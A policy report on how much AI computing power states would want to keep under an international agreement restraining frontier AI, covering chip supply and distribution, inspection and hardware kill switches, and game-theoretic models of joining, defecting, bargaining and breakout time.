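# Why states want to keep their access to computing power under an international AI agreement

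## What compute is and what a state could lose by limiting it

Researchers have proposed several international agreements to restrain the most advanced AI, and most would work by controlling the computer hardware used to build it. A state asked to accept such a limit will want to know how much computing power it would have left if the agreement failed. If it would have very little, and a rival could recover its own computing power sooner, signing would be a bet that the agreement will last. The state would then have reason to refuse, or to insist on keeping some of its computing power.

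*Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series as examples. During training, the chips process huge quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, which takes months for the most capable systems. Running a finished model, called inference, also requires chips for as long as anyone uses it.

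A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. H100-equivalents measure hardware by expressing a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

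### Why the limits would fall on chips

An agreement could restrict software or data, but both are hard to control. Anyone who has a program can copy it at almost no cost, and most of the data that developers use for the leading models is already public. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and large numbers of them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power at the start of 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judged that satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s.

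Counts of chips made from outside are still incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from public sources, traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Inspectors with a legal right to see sales records and enter buildings would presumably do better, but they would still start with at least hundreds of thousands of chips unaccounted for.

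Chips are also attractive because so few firms can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Belfield compared the AI supply chain, where many steps have between one and three manufacturers, with nuclear technology, where each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

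The memory count may need revising. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a market column, Heffernan cites Korean press reports that the Chinese firm CXMT has begun small-scale production of an advanced type of memory. Production at that scale makes little difference so far, but a long-lasting agreement would have to account for developments like this.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could, in the worst case, halt production of new AI chips altogether, because there are only a handful of factories to close. This helps anyone designing a limit, but a state that gave up its chips and later wanted to replace them could get new ones only from those same factories, and most states have none on their territory.

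### Which countries have it

The latest estimate comes from customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% to everyone else. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China's share is about 18% by number of chips but only 10% by computing power, because China relies more heavily on slower chips.

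An older estimate, still in circulation, gives the United States 75% of the world's compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) used these shares and put the American total at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents. That implies a world total of about 1.4 million, but The Decoder's figure for January 2026 was above 15 million. The older estimate therefore covered perhaps a tenth of the hardware, namely the large clusters that researchers could identify one by one. The apparent fall in China's share from 15% to 10% may reflect only the change of method.

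China's share is the least certain figure in these tables. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's earlier data on clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information comes out of China. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. A treaty that asked each party to cut its holdings by some percentage would need a starting figure, and the uncertainty in China's could be larger than the cut itself.

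Governments also don't necessarily control the compute counted in their country's share. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that customers abroad can rent time on a machine through the cloud, so its location does not determine who uses it. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) argues more broadly that a firm's headquarters or a factory on a country's soil is not enough to establish government control. It links Swiss-based companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one position is on Swiss territory. Vietnam shows the reverse, with more positions on its territory than its companies hold. Unlike nuclear warheads, most AI chips are owned by companies rather than governments, so a government that promised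 to limit them would first have to make its own companies comply.

### Three ways to lose access

A *regime* here means all of an agreement's rules, institutions and technical checks. It can reduce a state's access to compute in three ways, and the state could recover from some much faster than from others.

The bluntest way for a state to limit its compute is to destroy its chips or never buy them. It could then recover only as fast as factories supplied it with new ones. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that growth rate, all the AI chips ever sold have only about as much computing power as thirteen months of production at the current rate. So a state that had scrapped all its chips could, in theory, replace the lost computing power in a little over a year, if the factories had kept running and would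 sell it the same share of their output as before.

Both conditions are doubtful. An agreement that made states destroy chips would very likely have cut production as well. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that chip supply was already holding back data centre construction in 2026 and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to add (CNAS, 2026). The delay would also affect states unequally. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If both countries scrapped their chips and the agreement then broke down, the United States would probably rebuild with a far stronger chip supply than China, though it too would depend on Taiwan.

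Alternatively, an agreement could leave the chips where they are and limit what their owners may do with them. It might forbid training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, called a *compute threshold*, and send inspectors to check. A government could escape these limits almost immediately by expelling the inspectors. Its *breakout time*, the time it would need to obtain the forbidden capability after leaving the agreement, would then be roughly the length of a training run, or months. It could be much shorter if the agreement had restricted running a model that already existed. Technical restraints, such as a cap on how fast chips exchange data, would lengthen the breakout time by however long engineers took to remove them.

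In the remaining case, the chips survive but somebody else can switch them off, either through a kill switch in the hardware or because the chips have been moved to a site where another party controls the power supply. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed a tamper-resistant processor for each AI chip, called a flexHEG, that could stop the chip from working unless it installed an update about every three months, under rules that a group of states might control. Renting compute abroad carries a milder form of the same risk. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 came from overseas data centres, which a new American rule could now close to Chinese customers.

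In this case, the state doesn't control how quickly it recovers. Whoever holds the switch can restore access within moments or never restore it. Seizing the hardware may not help, since designers can make a chip disable itself permanently when someone tampers with it. A state locked out in this way would have to buy replacements, as it would if it had destroyed its chips.

The proposals tend to restrict how chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them: seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill-switches, and only two would cap chip production. The count doesn't show how heavily each proposal relies on a measure, but it suggests that the most common agreement would leave states with working chips, though in half of the proposals somebody could also switch those chips off. Which of these arrangements a state prefers will depend on whom it distrusts more, because if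 it could quickly abandon the limits, so could its rival.

### Why compute is harder to give up than a weapon

A country can scrap a missile without disrupting its factories, laboratories or hospitals. Limiting AI chips would disrupt other work, because the chips that could train a dangerous model are largely the same ones used for everything else. Epoch AI reports that developers use the same chips for research, training and serving customers. It also finds that the leading AI laboratories probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, so a cut in the total number of chips would fall largely on other users.

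The economic stake has grown quickly. La Nación's *La inteligencia artificial está convirtiendo a los proteccionistas en librecambistas* (2026) reports calculations by The Economist that put AI-related hardware at about a quarter of the world's imports, up from 15% in 2023. In the United States, spending on computers, telecommunications equipment and data-centre construction has reached 2.5% of GDP. Scientists also depend on the chips, and CNAS warned that rising prices could price them out even without an agreement.

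Armed forces and intelligence agencies use the same computing technology as civilians. According to *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a personal newsletter and a weak source, the US government has defended its export controls by citing uses including military planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and autonomous weapons. This overlap makes a limit on only some uses hard to check, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a hall full of chips whether they are being used to route lorries or plan an air campaign.

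Abecassis and colleagues say that a state without compute or leading models of its own faces a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". A dependent state rents its AI from a stronger power, which can copy its data, worsen the terms or cut off the service. A state that refuses to depend on anyone uses less AI and falls behind in productivity, science and military strength. They were arguing for a joint project among middle-sized countries, and the choice is probably less stark than they suggest. By their own account, freely downloadable models reduce foreign dependence without ending it. But a state needs chips to run these models, so they would help it less if it lost its chips.

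A limit on compute need not be broad. If it covered only the largest training runs, hospitals, banks and most laboratories might never notice it, and the state would forgo some future models while keeping nearly all its present uses. This is a serious argument for narrow rules, but enforcement tends to reach further than the prohibition itself. To be sure that no one is carrying out a forbidden training run, inspectors may have to watch every large group of chips, including those that do only permitted work. If the regime can also switch chips off, it could stop the permitted work too.

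Belfield proposes supplying advanced chips to states that join an agreement and refusing them to states that stay outside. Such an agreement could increase access for a country that has hardly any compute today, at least while it lasted. States with a lot of compute and poor prospects of replacing it have the most reason to fear being left with none, and China fits that description better than the United States does.

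### How an agreement could end

*Collapse* means any end to a regime, whether a member leaves, cheats without being caught, or finds that the rules no longer have any effect. Two routes to collapse matter most for deciding what states should keep. The first is disagreement among the members. AI changes fast, so the rules will need revision, and states that could agree on a limit one year may be unable to agree on its replacement a few years later. If their chips need jointly approved updates to run, a deadlock in negotiations could also leave the chips unusable.

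The second route is technical change. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a threshold that once covered every dangerous training run may later cover only some. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden facilities would fail first, since a small data centre looks much like any other building. A state could then comply fully with the agreement and still be unsafe.

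States would want a reserve of computing power in case an agreement ended. Chips that stand idle or restricted during an agreement form a *compute overhang*, which their owners could put to use all at once on the day it ended. A reserve that reassures one government therefore gives its neighbour a reason to fear a sudden rush to develop AI, and perhaps to start rushing first.

The evidence on how to weigh these dangers is uneven. Researchers can use formal models to work out what follows from assumptions about states' incentives, but not whether those assumptions hold. Hardware designs and draft treaties show what their designers and drafters think is possible or acceptable. Measurements of AI progress help to estimate how quickly a limit would become ineffective. Past arms agreements and the scramble for chips since 2024 provide evidence of what governments do when they fear losing access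 to something vital, but neither is a test of a binding international limit on compute, because no state has yet signed one.

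## Game models of joining an agreement that may fail

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It helps clarify what a government would have to believe before it signed an agreement, but nobody can use it to predict how much computing power that government will insist on keeping. Most of the models have only two players, a handful of numbers and one decision, and many of the numbers are guesses because they cannot be measured.

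### A race between two blocs

The model closest to the question is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which studies what states could do with flexHEG processors. In this model, two states or blocs have an agreement that restrains AI development. Each side can comply or *defect*, which means to break the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage. Once one side discovers that the other has defected, it stops complying too, and they race until one wins.

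Aarne and Petrie score every outcome against the value of the agreement, which they set at 1. Winning the race safely is worth U(W), so a U(W) of 2 describes a state that prizes dominance twice as highly as the present balance of power. Losing is worth 0. A catastrophe, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over the AI systems, is also worth 0 to both sides, and P(doom) is its probability if they race. P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins given that it defected first. A defector can therefore expect

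U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D)

and has no reason to defect as long as this product is below 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's worked example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, so the product is 1.35 × P(W|D), which stays below 1 if P(W|D) is below 0.74. To see a gain in cheating, a state would have to believe it had about a three-in-four chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think inspection could probably prevent such high odds, because a rival that quickly learns of the violation can respond before the cheat has built much of a lead. With very fast detection, P(W|D) would stay close to 0.5.

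Aarne and Petrie started their 10% risk estimate from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raised the estimate because the survey answers allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate, and probably left out lesser disasters such as a war over AI. They had less evidence for U(W). A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put it between 2 and 10, while one that cared only about keeping what it has would put it near 1.

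The choice of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise, and the result is very sensitive to it. If U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is unchanged, the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.56, so a modest head start would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. If U(W) is above about 2.2, a state would gain by defecting even if P(W|D) were only 0.5, and no inspection system could hold the agreement together, however fast it worked. A higher P(doom) raises the limit, which at a U(W) of 2 is 0.75 if P(doom) is one third.

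Aarne and Petrie also give a risk threshold above which nobody would defect, whatever the chance of winning. They print it as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which must be a slip, since it would mean that a larger payoff from winning made states easier to deter. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in their own condition gives P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The corrected threshold is 33% for a U(W) of 1.5 and 75% for a U(W) of 4. The printed formula gives 67% and 25%, so in the second case it understates the risk needed to deter defection. The 0.74 figure does not depend on the misprint.

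They acknowledge the model's shortcomings. It treats defeat as being as bad as catastrophe, though most governments would rather lose to a rival than perish along with it. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit of 0.74 would fall to about 0.68. The model also treats violations as all or nothing, whereas real governments quarrel over a refused inspection or a suspicious research programme, and might settle the dispute afterwards by accepting more intrusive checks. A state that was sure of winning could use part of its lead to work on safety, so the model overstates how strongly a high P(doom) would motivate such a state to keep to the agreement.

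### When nobody cheats and the agreement still ends

In this model, an agreement ends only if somebody breaks it, but real agreements can also end through deadlock or technical change. The extension below is an illustration made for this report, and Aarne and Petrie did not propose it. It uses their values and adds numbers that no measurement supports.

Let q be the chance that the agreement collapses although nobody chose to end it, and let w be a state's chance of winning the race that follows. Suppose that the two sides are evenly matched today. A state that stays out has to race at once, and can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675. A state that joins gets 1 if the agreement lasts and a race on new odds if it doesn't:

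value of joining = (1 − q) + q × 1.35 × w

If the collapse leaves the state as well placed as it was before joining, w is 0.5 and joining is better at any q below 1. Even an agreement that will almost certainly fail is then worth signing, because the worst outcome is the race that would have happened anyway. But if the state has lost compute that its rival kept, and w drops to 0.1, joining is better only when q is below about 0.38.

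| Chance of winning after a collapse (w) | Value of the race that follows | Joining is better if the chance of collapse (q) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 0.405 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 38% |

The value of w depends on how much compute both the state and its rival keep. Two equal powers each have an even chance whether they both keep all their chips or both scrap nine-tenths of them, but a state that keeps half its compute is at a serious disadvantage if its rival keeps everything. It also depends on how quickly each side can rebuild, so equal cuts may not leave equal odds. China's weaker chip supply could leave it with a much lower w even if a treaty cut American and Chinese holdings by the same percentage.

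Lopsided odds can also give the stronger side a reason to cause a collapse, perhaps by refusing every proposal for new rules. If one state's w is 0.1, its rival's is 0.9, and the rival can expect 1.35 × 0.9 = 1.215 from a collapse, more than the 1 it gets from the agreement. For neither side to prefer a collapse, each side's chance of winning afterwards must be between 0.26 and 0.74. At 0.26, the weaker state can accept a risk of collapse of up to 50%.

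This calculation leaves out the value of the years before the collapse, which might be worth a good deal, so it makes joining look worse than it is. It also assumes that P(doom) stays at 10% after the collapse. The risk could be higher if both sides had large reserves and rushed to use them, and at 30% even a state with an unchanged w of 0.5 should join only if q is below about 68%. Equal reserves protect each state from the other but not from this more dangerous race, which is the problem of compute overhang. The risk could instead be below 10% if researchers had used the pause to make AI safer.

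### Promises that nobody can enforce

Other states would have little reason to trust a stronger state's promise not to exploit its advantage if the agreement failed, and political scientists have studied why. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war is costly and they could in principle agree on its likely result instead. He showed that settlements both sides prefer to fighting exist under very broad conditions, and that essentially two mechanisms can prevent states from reaching them. One is private information. States know more about their own strength and resolve than their opponents do, and they have reasons to mislead. The other is the *commitment problem*, where a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later want to break.

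Commitment problems are worst when power shifts far and fast. A state that is weakening slowly can renegotiate as it goes, but one that expects its rival to dominate it within a year has a reason to attack now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. In that case the AI race shifts the balance of power, but an agreement on compute could also shift it if it required one side to destroy chips it could not soon replace.

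The weaker state could suffer even if the agreement never collapsed. To extend the illustration, suppose that the agreement's benefits are worth 2, that the two states can divide them as they like, and that one state has let its w fall to 0.1. Its rival can now threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. The rival expects 1.215 from a race, so it will not accept less, which leaves at most 0.785 for the weaker state. The weaker state expects only 0.135 from a race and might have to accept any share above that. It could have had 0.675 by staying out, so it would regret signing unless it bargained very well. A reserve of compute would therefore give it bargaining power inside the agreement as well as insurance against its collapse.

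Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, put bargaining and enforcement into one model. Two states first bargain over which of two possible deals to adopt, each holding out in the hope that the other will give way. They then have to keep the deal, and each can cheat for a while before the other notices. A deal is enforceable if, for each state,

r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

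where r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is the time a cheat goes unnoticed, a is what cheating brings in per year, z is the state's yearly share under the deal and c is what it loses per year once cooperation has ended. Patience and quick detection make a deal easier to enforce. A small share makes it harder, because a state with poor terms has more to gain from cheating.

A state that would suffer badly from a breakdown has a strong reason to comply. Compute held in reserve reduces that harm (c) and so weakens the reason. With an equal split (z = 0.5) and a = 2, for example, cutting c from 1 to 0.2 nearly halves the longest detection delay that the deal can survive. The reserve that makes a government willing to sign therefore also makes it more willing to cheat or leave, and inspectors would have to detect cheating faster to compensate.

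Fearon's more surprising result is that states find it harder to agree on terms when they expect an agreement to last longer. Political scientists had generally thought that expecting a long relationship helps states cooperate, because cheats have more to lose. Fearon agreed that it helps with enforcement. But if the terms will apply for decades, states have more reason to hold out for good ones, and a year's delay matters little by comparison. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the model's least efficient outcome, they then have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. If they discount the future by only 5%, his formula gives 39%. He cautioned that the result depends partly on allowing only two possible deals. When states can offer compromises, bargaining theory gives no clear answer.

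A treaty on compute would lead to this sort of hard bargaining, since the rules on who keeps what could fix the balance of power for as long as they lasted. A short-term, renewable agreement should be quicker to negotiate, but each renewal could end in deadlock, so q would probably be higher.

Fearon also pointed out that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect no one can enforce. They may stay away, or sign something vague for political purposes. Many governments could therefore fear that an agreement would collapse without any of them raising that objection in negotiations.

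### What inspectors learn

Quick detection helps in every one of these models, but states often refuse the inspections that could speed it up. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another might monitor it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or arm itself than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no deal is possible. An appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

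They also found that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on their assumption that a conflict always leaves the two sides with less to share. Aarne and Petrie do not assume this about a race for AI. In their model, if U(W) is above about 2.2 and the risk is 10%, the race is worth more to the two sides combined than the agreement, and perfect inspection would not help.

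Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. To be sure that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That attributes a lot to one cause, but captured recordings of Saddam's meetings do show him and his officials worrying about what inspectors would learn.

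The trade-off can also become milder. In the talks on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections of its own plants on the same terms. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could tell a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting military strength.

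According to Coe and Vaynman, how severe the trade-off would be for compute depends on how closely the forbidden activity resembles ordinary civilian work and on what other secrets inspectors would find in the same place. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to building bombers. Large data centres resemble battleships in that outsiders can find them, but the work inside them is more like aircraft because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. Companies own most AI chips, which should ease the trade-off because a commercial data centre probably holds fewer state secrets than a military base. This would help less where armed forces rent space in the same buildings.

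A reserve of compute makes the problem worse. An inspector who confirms the size of a reserve also learns where it is and perhaps which power lines feed it. Even after the state expels the inspector, a rival could use that knowledge to sabotage the reserve on the day the agreement ended. Inspection can therefore lower w even if no chips are removed. A cautious government might want to scatter or hide its reserve, but a hidden reserve would look like cheating to everyone else.

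Coe and Vaynman suggest handing the inspections to a third party that would report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust that party, and they have a reason not to, because the UN inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated. Chips that report a few agreed facts about their use might reveal less than human inspectors.

A heavier penalty deters cheating, but it may also deter states from joining if inspectors sometimes accuse innocent states. Suppose cheating would gain a state 0.08 and honest membership is worth 0.325 more than staying out, as in the even race above when there is no risk of collapse. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of honest members, any penalty between about 0.18 and 6.5 deters cheating and keeps membership worthwhile. If they catch 12% and wrongly accuse 10%, the penalty must be above 4 to deter cheating and below 3.25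 to attract members, so no penalty works, though more accurate inspection would solve the problem.

Coe and Vaynman agree that a modest rate of false alarms does little harm, but that a high rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because a state may suffer even if it complies. Switching off a state's chips would be an especially risky penalty, because if the agreement collapsed soon after a false alarm, the state would enter the race without those chips.

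### The leader who expects to win

The main objection is that a state confident of winning the race will not join on any terms. Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join as another round of the same game, in which the leading state starts with a better chance of winning. They write that, given plausible values, joining may still make sense for a state with an 80% chance of winning. But the objection has real force when the terms are equal, because at their own central values such a state can expect 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race and only 1 from the agreement. It would join if it put U(W) below about 1.39, or P(doom) above about 17%.

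Aarne and Petrie note that the lagging state could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. In this example the leader needs slightly more than 0.08 extra. The laggard expects only 0.27 from a race, so it could give up far more than 0.08 and still come out ahead. Even a leader certain of victory expects only 1.35 from a race, and a laggard that gave up 0.35 to keep it in the agreement would be left with 0.65 instead of nothing. This assumes that the laggard can offer something the leader values as much as the laggard does. If U(W) is above about 2.2, the agreement provides too little value for any concession to satisfy both sides, whatever the odds of the race.

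The form of the concession matters as much as its size. Letting the leader keep a larger reserve of compute might be the easiest concession to offer, but it would lower the laggard's w. If it also raised the leader's w above 0.74, the leader would be better off if the agreement collapsed. Trade benefits that continue only while the agreement lasts would give the leader a reason to preserve it. Fearon found that lopsided deals are generally harder to enforce, but that a weak state tolerates them more readily because it has more to lose from a breakdown. A laggard with little to fall back on might therefore accept poor terms and keep to them, though perhaps only until it had built up a reserve.

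The state that refuses to join could also be the laggard rather than the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically valuable thinking. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, then varies the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Both states tend to race when they are close together, but when the gap is wider, in some cases the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake.

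In other cases, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears being the only one to pause. Retained compute would presumably help most here, because a state that could restart quickly would risk less by pausing first. But a leader is more inclined to race when it is more certain that superintelligence is possible, so the objection still applies to a leader that believes it knows how to build it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also do not consider what a state would have left if a pause failed.

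In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continuously adjust their speed, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, restraint is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

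Under restraint, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the threshold, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. It does this without a treaty or a concession because the disaster would hurt it as much as anyone. Both firms do at least as well under mutual restraint as in a race when the yearly risk from racing is at least (1 − g) × (α − β). Here g is the speed at which safety improves, as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both advance at top speed. If profits grow 10% a year and safety improves at half the firms' top speed, the critical risk is 5% a year.

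Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If rivals learn of a firm's progress only after a delay, the firm can build a larger lead before they respond. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer delay makes abandoning restraint more attractive. A leader confident that it can hide its progress might therefore refuse an agreement even if it takes the danger seriously.

A firm that pauses in this model also keeps everything it has built and can restart at any time. A leading state would be in a similar position if an agreement left its chips idle but ready to run when the agreement ended. If the agreement required it to scrap those chips, it would give up part of its lead as well as its speed, and it would sign only if it got a larger concession or feared disaster more.

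## Models of a pause while compute keeps growing

States protect themselves by keeping their chips under an agreement and buying more, but larger stocks shorten breakout time, so each side has less time to respond if the other cheats. Larger stocks could also make the race that follows faster and more dangerous if the agreement collapses.

### A frozen gap and a shrinking window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their data centres keep expanding. The model is partly a test of Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Under Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI is at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited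 clusters.

In Gan's model, one country leads and the other follows six months behind. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering work of AI research, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get from 0 to 1. Installed compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles once a year.

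The pause stops capability research in both countries, so the gap between them stays fixed. Safety research continues and compute keeps growing. Now suppose that the follower secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused. Each month, it gains

progress from its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The second term is diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but the follower has less to learn as the gap closes and has to rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead.

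A follower that waits before cheating has more chips to close the same gap. Its research goes faster, so the time it needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months after a year of pause and 5.7 months after two. A leader that takes ten months to discover the violation would be in time if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

Gan contrasts this result with the shifts in power that the political scientist Robert Powell analysed in 2006, because here the visible balance doesn't change. An inspector who compared the two countries' best AI systems every few months would find the same gap each time, even though the time available to respond to a breakout kept falling.

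### When both countries would still comply

Gan adds a game about whether the two countries would accept monitoring and comply at a given review date. The countries have to pay for inspections, unlike in the previous section's join-or-defect model. C is the value of mutual compliance, B is the value of a breakout that the rival doesn't answer in time, and R is the value of an open race. In the main example, these are 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0 for both countries. Inspectors detect a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and each country pays k × m for the inspections, with k set at 27.

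The inspections must deter cheating. A cheat who is caught in time gets only R, because the other country restarts, while one who isn't caught gets B. With a short response window, inspectors have to look harder to have the same chance of catching a cheat. They must also cost each country no more than it gains by cooperating, which is C − R. Both requirements hold if

ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] / window ≤ (C − R) / k

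With Gan's numbers, the left side is 0.383 divided by the window in months and the right side is 0.0556, so the window must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
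|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than either country gained from the agreement, and both would refuse to pay.

In this example, only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country would lose far more by being caught than it would gain by cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a government that wanted protection from such a gamble would need much closer inspection.

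The threat to restart must also be credible. A country that discovers cheating expects a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts. It needs working chips to restart quickly, which is a point in favour of letting states keep them. If restarting takes one month, the agreement holds until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and if it takes two months, until month 10.9. By the same arithmetic, the agreement could not work even at the start if restarting took more than about five months. A country that had scrapped its chips would probably need longer than that to replace them.

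### What moves the date

Gan chose the values of C, B and R without evidence, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The result changes a great deal with some assumptions and hardly at all with others.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
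| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| Leader would get 60% of the control at stake in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Getting from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

The row on equal compute shows a problem for anyone designing an agreement. A lagging state would be more willing to sign if it could build up to the leader's level of compute. But a follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind in capability, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, such an agreement could at least begin.

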